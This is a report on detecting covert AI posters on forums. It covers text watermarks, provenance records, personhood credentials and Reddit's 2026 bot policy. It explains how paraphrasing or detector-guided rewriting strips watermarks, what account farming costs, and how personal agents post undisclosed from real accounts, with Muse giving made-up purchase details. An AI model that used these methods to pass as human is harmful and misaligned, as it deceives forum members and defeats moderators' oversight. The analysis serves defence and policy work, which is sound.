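A published version of this test detected SynthID-Text on an open model but never found a watermark on Claude Fable, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov showed that this could happen if the watermark skips any sequence of tokens that has already appeared in the prompt, because the test would then examine exactly the text that isn't marked. A redesigned test did find a shift, but Claude had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was "inconclusive" under the original plan. An unwatermarked open model could also produce a shift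 of similar size. Outsiders without the key therefore can't reliably establish that a model has a watermark, let alone recognise it in a stranger's comment.

### How well OpenAI's detector does

Rijo reports detection rates that OpenAI has published for textGrain. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

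The hypothetical watermark with 60% green tokens would do about as well at 400 tokens and slightly worse at 200, so it gives a reasonable estimate for short replies. A 40-token reply with this watermark would pass a 1% threshold only about 14% of the time. According to United Nations University, the EU's code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens from its marking rules.

A false positive rate of 1% is too high for searching a whole forum. Suppose covert participants write 0.2% of its comments, as on r/ChangeMyView, and all of them use a watermarked OpenAI model. If every comment had 200 tokens, only 14% of the flagged comments would be theirs, even if nobody else used AI.

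Unlike most classifiers on an unfamiliar forum, a watermark lets its operator calculate in advance how much a stricter threshold will reduce false alarms. If textGrain's scores follow bell curves of the usual width, a threshold of z = 4 would find about half of the watermarked 400-token passages, and 97% of the passages it flagged would carry the mark.

### What editing does to the mark

When someone changed a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17%. A loss that large may seem surprising, since three quarters of the text was still there. But a checker needs the preceding tokens to work out which choice the key favoured. If it uses the previous four, a token still counts only when it and all four before it are unchanged. With a quarter of the tokens changed at random, that is true of 0.75^5, or 24%, of positions. (The window textGrain uses may be different.)

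Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, but a complete rewrite will. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed an early scheme of this kind in 2022, agrees that the method doesn't reduce the quality of the text. But his *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* says that people can remove such watermarks with a little extra work, for instance by having an open model paraphrase the text.

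In tests of other watermarks, detection depended heavily on whether the person rewriting the text could consult the detector. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a watermark for open models that still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 after automatic paraphrasing. In a second test, the rewriting software checked eight versions against the detector and kept the one that scored lowest. At a 1% false positive rate, recall fell to 3%, and a competing watermark was never detected.

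This gives providers a good reason to restrict access to their detectors, even though doing so shuts out moderators. Anyone can become a moderator by starting a subreddit, so a tool open to all moderators would also be open to operators who wanted to test their text before posting it. A platform could run the check itself and keep the scores private, but it would need an agreement with each provider.

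When access is restricted, outsiders must trust whatever result the provider gives them. *VOW* (2026) proposes a way for an outside party to verify that the result matches a key the provider has committed to. According to the paper, a positive result applies only to text that is still fairly intact.

### Models without marks, and false marks

An operator who downloads a model controls the software that chooses each token, so they can leave out a watermark applied at that stage. Developers could instead build the watermark into the model. *OpenStamp* (2026) does this by altering the weights of the last layer, which turns the network's calculations into scores for each token. It reports that the watermark withstands paraphrasing and further training better than earlier watermarks do.

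A watermark would help only with models whose developers add one. Older models without watermarks are already on people's computers, and a law can't remove them. They may be less capable than the newest models, but readers in the Collective Turing Test found Llama 3 harder to recognise than GPT-4o, so an old model can be good enough for forum conversation.

People can also forge watermarks. Someone who had worked out a watermark's pattern could write marked text without the provider's model, for instance to embarrass the provider. A study for the European Commission (2026) counts how hard a watermark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability. Forgery seems less dangerous to ordinary forum members, because an attacker would have to get them to post the forged text from their own accounts.

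Genuine watermarks on members' posts are more likely to cause unfair accusations. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. The German historian who has a chatbot translate each answer would therefore score as high as a covert participant, and pooling the posts would make the evidence look stronger. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned of the same problem for press officers who tidy their own drafts with Claude. Light proofreading should be safer, because only the few words that Claude changes can carry the mark.

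If most of a forum's AI text comes from real members who write with a chatbot's help, even a perfect watermark detector would mostly flag those members' comments.

Failing to find a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote a reply. Suppose 1% of a forum's short replies come from covert language model participants, half of whom use a watermarked model, and the detector finds 14% of the watermarked replies. A reply in which the detector finds no watermark still has a 0.94% chance of being covert, only slightly below the original 1%.

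### Signed records

For images, providers can also attach a provenance record. The main standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), stores a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits in its metadata. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Camera manufacturers use the standard too, so a record can show whether an image came from a camera or a model.

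Taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can easily remove the record. OpenAI therefore also adds an invisible watermark to its images, which contains less information but may survive a screenshot. The tools for checking images are public, unlike the text detectors, so a moderator could use them on a suspicious profile picture. They wouldn't reveal that a picture was a stolen photograph of a real person.

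A forum comment usually has no file that could hold a record of where the text came from. The site receives only the text, so any metadata is lost when someone copies a comment out of a chatbot. A watermark survives copying and even retyping because it is in the words.

A forum could sign each comment when a member submits it. The signature would prove which account sent the text and that nobody had changed it since, but the member could still have copied every word from a chatbot. Unlike a camera, which can record the light that reaches its sensor, a keyboard can't record how someone came up with a sentence.

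#### Recording the act of writing

A forum could preserve some of a comment's history by recording how the member wrote it, including the pauses, deletions and rearrangements. The software could sign this recording and attach it to the finished text. The recording would show when someone pasted in whole paragraphs, but that person could claim to have drafted them elsewhere.

No one seems to have published a test, on a forum, of a scheme that records how members type their comments. A convincing test would have to compare comments that people composed with comments they retyped from a chatbot, and with the output of software that imitates human typing. It would also have to include members who dictate or use assistive technology, because their recordings might look artificial. Even if the scheme worked, many people would not want a forum, especially a support forum, to keep sentences they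 had decided not to post.

### Which operators a watermark could expose

Watermark detection is most likely to work against an operator who uses a watermarked model, posts long comments with little editing and keeps the same account for months. Such an operator may not know about the watermark or may not expect anyone to look for it. A platform that already suspected the account could collect its posts and ask the model's provider to check them together.

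The Zurich team used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If someone repeated the experiment with current versions, only the Claude comments would be certain to carry a watermark. Suppose Claude wrote a fifth of one account's comments and its watermark was as strong as the one in the worked example. A single Claude comment of 300 tokens would usually score below the z threshold of 4, but testing 90 of the account's comments together would give an average z of about 6.6.

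Anthropic could then say with great confidence that Claude had written part of the account's text. The moderators would still have to find out whether a person had used Claude for translation, though they might be able to tell from 90 comments with contradictory life stories. Somebody would also have had to suspect the account first, unless Reddit had arranged to check every account routinely.

The same team could have avoided all of this by not using Claude. OpenAI's API adds no mark unless the customer asks for one, and operators can run Llama without one on their own machines. A watermark is also unlikely to expose an operator who rewrites every comment or only occasionally posts a line or two.

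## Proof that a person is behind an account

A watermark can show that Claude wrote a comment, but not whether the account belongs to a historian who needed a translation or to an invented persona. A site that uses proof of personhood asks for evidence that a person is behind the account instead of analyzing the text, ideally without learning who that person is.

This evidence doesn't get weaker as models write better, and people with a formal style are no more likely to fail the check than anyone else. But a covert model participant also has a person behind it, its operator. Some checks show only that a person was present, and better ones also show that this person has no other account on the site, but none shows who writes the posts.

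Websites have long used puzzles called CAPTCHAs to tell people from software, but these no longer work well. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that passes every challenge in reCAPTCHAv2, a widely used version, with no more attempts than a person needs.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out the best-known design. They based it on two things that AI systems could not do at the time: pass as a person in the physical world, and forge advanced cryptography. The process has these steps:

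1. A person gives an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that depends on having appeared somewhere in person. A passport would do.
2. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, then issues one.
3. The person's phone or computer stores the credential.
4. When the person joins a forum, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic message that convinces the forum that the device holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
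5. The device also sends a pseudonym that it uses only on that forum.
6. After a while the credential expires or the person has to confirm it again, which limits the use of stolen and sold credentials.

The pseudonym is what allows a forum to count people it can't identify. In a simplified version, the device holds a secret number s that the issuer never sees, and calculates

pseudonym = H(s, name of the site),

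where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. One person always gets the same pseudonym on the same forum, so the forum can refuse a second account, or a new account after a ban. On another forum the same secret gives an unrelated pseudonym. If the two forums compare their lists, they find nothing in common, even with the issuer's help.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person, so that no single institution decides who can take part. This loosens the limit on accounts, because one person can hold four accounts on a forum that accepts four issuers.

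#### A version built on European identity wallets

Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed and proposes building on the digital wallets that EU law requires every member state to offer residents. These wallets hold official identity data. But a site that requests data from the wallet directly has to register with the authorities, and sites could link a person's visits if the wallet showed them the same credential each time.

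Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites. The issuer checks the wallet and provides a limited number of tokens, which it signs without seeing them. The person's browser uses up a token at each site, and the site learns only that the token is valid.

These tokens contain no pseudonym, so a forum could not recognise a banned person who returned with a new token. If a forum asked for a token only at registration, an operator could add accounts each time the issuer handed out new tokens. To prevent this, the forum would have to ask every member for a new token in each period. The limit on tokens per person also depends on a wallet function that is not yet in place.

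### What the available checks prove

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone, computer or password manager stores for one site. To log in, the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face or a code, and the device signs a message from the site. Apple's Face ID, for example, compares the user's face with the one enrolled on that phone, and the site receives only the result. One person can set up passkeys for any number of accounts, and the site can't detect that the same finger unlocked them all.

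World ID is the largest attempt to prove that each user is a unique person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project behind it. According to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026), a device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, and a signed copy of the face image stays on the user's phone. By the company's own count, about 18 million people had been scanned when Porcelli wrote. World has since made its app available in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb for its "Proof of Human", according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

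A government document gives a forum more information than it needs, and checking one online may be less reliable than it seems. Adler and colleagues point out that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

| Check | Was a person involved? | Does it limit accounts per person? | What does the site learn about identity? |
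|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or device face check | Probably | No | Nothing |
| World ID from an Orb | Yes, at the Orb | Yes, if the site allows one account per ID | Nothing |
| Government document, checked online | Usually | Yes, if the checking service looks for repeats | Possibly the legal name, unless an outside service keeps it |
| Porcelli's wallet tokens (proposed) | Yes, when the issuer checks the wallet | Partly, once wallets support the limit | Nothing |

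Email addresses and phone numbers don't belong in the table, because neither is scarce. In October 2026 a phone number that would pass X's sign-up check cost 31 cents, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

A service can tie a verified person to what they are doing at the moment only if it has something to compare. World's product for Zoom calls compares the picture taken by the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the video. A text forum has no video, and even a matching face would not show who wrote a comment. On Zoom itself, the verification badge stays active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days.

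### Reddit's policy of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, announced a policy under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) divides it into four parts:

- **Labels:** Permitted automated accounts get an "App" label. Help Net Security adds that those built with Reddit's own tools get a separate one, "Developer Platform App", and that Reddit encourages people to keep automation and personal use in different accounts.
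- **Removals:** Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. This was an existing effort, not a new one.
- **Human checks:** If an account behaves suspiciously, for example by posting very fast, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it. It may restrict accounts that fail.
- **Reports:** Reddit plans to make suspected bots easier to report, and to take account of comments in which members call somebody a bot.

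Huffman said the checks would be rare and would not apply to the whole site. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that the first methods were passkeys and Face ID, and that Reddit was still considering World ID. Novaknown listed World ID among the available methods in November but did not say when Reddit had adopted it.

Reddit uses government documents only where age verification laws require them, as in the United Kingdom, Australia and, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), some American states. In the announcement, Huffman called document checks the "least preferred" option and acknowledged that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

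The policy does not restrict AI-written posts. Huffman called AI writing annoying but "part of how people will communicate in the future", and left communities to make their own rules. In the many subreddits with no rule against it, a member who passes the check can keep posting a chatbot's text.

#### A check that starts with a suspicion

Reddit asks only accounts it already suspects to prove that a person is behind them, so the check can't find a covert participant that its other systems have missed. The 13 Zurich accounts that remained active on r/ChangeMyView would probably never have received a request. If they had, a researcher could have used a phone to pass the check.

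The check is more useful for protecting people whom the software has wrongly flagged. Suppose the test flags 90 covert participants and 99 human members in a community of 10,000, and that 95% of those humans and half of the operators pass a human check. Reddit would restrict 45 covert participants and about five people, so 90% of its restrictions would be right. If it had banned everyone the test flagged, 48% of its bans would have been right. But the other 45 covert participants would remain in the community, having passed a human check.

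Some users feared they would fail verification. One said they had lost an Instagram account after a false flag and that sending in video recordings had not restored it. Others worried that people could trigger a demand for verification by calling an opponent a bot. This fear is reasonable, given how Twitter users called their opponents bots. PPC Land notes that Huffman described no specific safeguards against such reports.

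Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it has asked for proof since March, or how many passed. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit also plans to start testing a login-only version of the site in the last quarter of 2026, partly to stop AI companies from copying its content. This should make little difference to covert participants, who already have to log in to post.

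### When the person is real but the writing isn't

The simplest way to defeat a personhood check is for a real person to pass it and then post a model's text. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's check because each had a researcher behind it. That is true of passkeys, but a strict limit of one account per person would have been a bigger obstacle. The team tried to launch 34 accounts, so it would have needed 34 people willing to lend their names or have their irises scanned.

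Some people will pass these checks on someone else's behalf. Idena, an earlier system, verified humans through simultaneous tests, and Porcelli notes that its users' keys ended up rented out to "puppeteers". If sites let one credential verify an unlimited number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to an AI system. By 2010, people were already solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand.

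People may risk less by lending a credential that protects their privacy well. If a ban on one forum doesn't affect the holder anywhere else, someone who has never wanted to use that forum loses almost nothing by lending their credential for it. Regular renewal helps, because the operator has to go back to the lender each time. A repeated face match, like World's, would help more.

#### The price of a hundred personas

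In November 2026, Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for $0.093 each and accounts registered in 2022 for $0.555 each. Suppose an operator wants 100 personas, the forum bans half of them every month, and the operator replaces the banned ones 12 times. That takes 100 + 12 × 50 = 700 accounts. Suppose also that, under a limit of one account per person, people charge $20 to register an account and hand it over.

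| | New accounts, no limit | Accounts from 2022, no limit | One account per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 personas | $9 | $56 | $2,000 |
| Each replacement of 50 | $5 | $28 | $1,000 |
| Whole year, 700 accounts | $65 | $389 | $14,000 |

The limit makes the operation about 215 times as expensive as it would be with new accounts. The operator also has to find 700 different people, any of whom might talk to a moderator or a journalist. If the forum accepted four issuers and each person registered one account through each issuer, 175 people would be enough.

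The $20 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At $1 per account, the year would cost $700, about 11 times the price without a limit, but a marketing company could easily afford that. World's history suggests that some people would accept modest rewards. It attracted users by giving them cryptocurrency for having their eyes scanned, and Torpey reports that courts and regulators in Kenya and the Philippines found that such payments made people's consent invalid.

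Reddit's passkey check adds much less work. If Reddit checked one account in ten and each check took two minutes, the operator would spend an extra 20 minutes on the first hundred personas.

None of these systems places an extra burden on an operator with one persona, because one real person is enough to verify it. Adler and colleagues accept this, but reply that a single account spreading false claims has less effect without other accounts to amplify it, and that a site can keep the person out after a ban. Their reply is persuasive for fake reviews and for opinions meant to look popular, but less so for r/ChangeMyView, where each comment had to persuade by itself.

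### Personal agents with real people's accounts

People can let an AI agent handle parts of their online life. Two of the main consumer agents in late 2026 are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both can use a person's emails, logins and calendar. These agents are a hard case for proof of personhood because the account's owner is a real person who can pass any check.

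Agents can already publish some things. Bode (2026), in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, lists selling items on Facebook Marketplace among Muse's tasks, where a listing is a public post from a real person's account. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can navigate supported public websites and fill in supported fields, pausing when it needs confirmation. A forum's reply box is also a text field, though not every forum is necessarily supported.

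There are also connectors made for posting. Blotato sells one and explains how to link social media accounts to ChatGPT. It says that OpenAI's business and education plans allow actions such as publishing, but its Pro plan for individuals does not. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these agents comment on forums.

Suppose a member of a cycling forum has an agent answer questions about bicycle repairs without telling anyone. Other members think they are talking to the account's owner. The account has become a covert participant, although a person may have used it honestly for ten years. Its age and reputation are now misleading evidence that a person is writing the replies. If the agent has access to the owner's emails, it may be able to use details from the owner's life instead of inventing them.

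Some evidence would remain. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so a platform might notice activity from a data centre instead of the owner's phone. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that are active at all hours. Mistakes could also reveal an agent. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal company posts reporting that Muse had given made-up information about purchases and sent users chats that seemed meant for other people. On a forum, a misdirected message could expose the owner's private life as well as the agent.

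Large sites can try to keep agents out. Bode writes that Amazon blocked Muse almost at once. Reddit's advice to use separate accounts for automation would solve the problem if owners followed it, but a personal agent is meant to act as its owner. The "App" label could also end up on the wrong accounts. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores and might receive the label despite writing every comment by hand.

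Proponents of personhood credentials don't try to exclude agents. Adler and colleagues list delegation as a benefit, because an agent could show that some real person is answerable for it, and a site could suspend that person's credential if the agent cheated. Porcelli's design also lets a person vouch for a program, and Porcelli acknowledges that a machine may have written a page that a person vouches for. World has outlined possible checks for agents too. Someone selling a bicycle may only need to know that a real buyer is behind the agent. But someone who has described a bereavement to strangers probably wants to know whether a person read it, which no credential can show.

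### What the checks would cost members

Someone who needs anonymity to criticise a government or write about an abusive partner has to believe that nobody can connect their personhood credential to their posts. The cryptography may be sound, but few members can check it, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that fear alone could keep people from speaking. The credential also doesn't stop sites from tracking visitors by other means, such as their browsers. A dishonest site could also pretend that a credential needs renewing and ask for a photograph of a passport.

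It is easier to estimate how many people these checks would exclude. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to an estimate cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees often struggle to get or keep one. Wallets issued to EU residents would not help a forum's members in Brazil. People without a passport could use an Orb if there is one nearby and their government permits it. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning in 2024 after finding that its collection of face and iris images was excessive.

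Credential issuers could gain a great deal of power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a private company could change its terms once forums depended on it. Age checks in the United States show how quickly such a market can concentrate. Porcelli cites a measurement that one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify ages in states where the law requires it, often collecting face photographs, identity documents and the name of the site the person is visiting.

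Proponents have replies to most of these objections. Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers, outside audits and storing as little data as possible. Porcelli argues that European governments already hold the identity data, so no new register is needed, and that the issuer in the middle never learns which sites a person visits. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, cites the project's open-source code as a reason people needn't hand their photographs to anyone at the company. That addresses the worry about secret copies, but not the regulators' objection that people had agreed to the scan because of the payment.

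Another reply is that the credential can be optional, but this protects people less than it seems to, because others may draw conclusions from its absence. Adler and colleagues expect readers to discount people who choose not to verify, and they use the same logic to argue that unverified AI agents would look suspicious. Suspicion of unverified accounts would mostly be unfair. If 1% of a forum's accounts are covert, and 80% of the human members but only 20% of the covert participants have a credential, an account without one still has a 96% chance of belonging to a person.

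Credentials look best when compared with what sites might do otherwise. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions overwhelmed by AI accounts may turn to identification systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online. This is plausible, since Reddit already uses document checks where the law requires them, although those laws concern age rather than bots.

A forum can exclude fewer people by asking for proof only where the number of accounts matters. Adler and colleagues say that credentials are less likely to exclude people if sites require them for extra features and not for the basic service. A support forum might require a credential for voting or for sending private messages to strangers, and let anyone ask for help without one.
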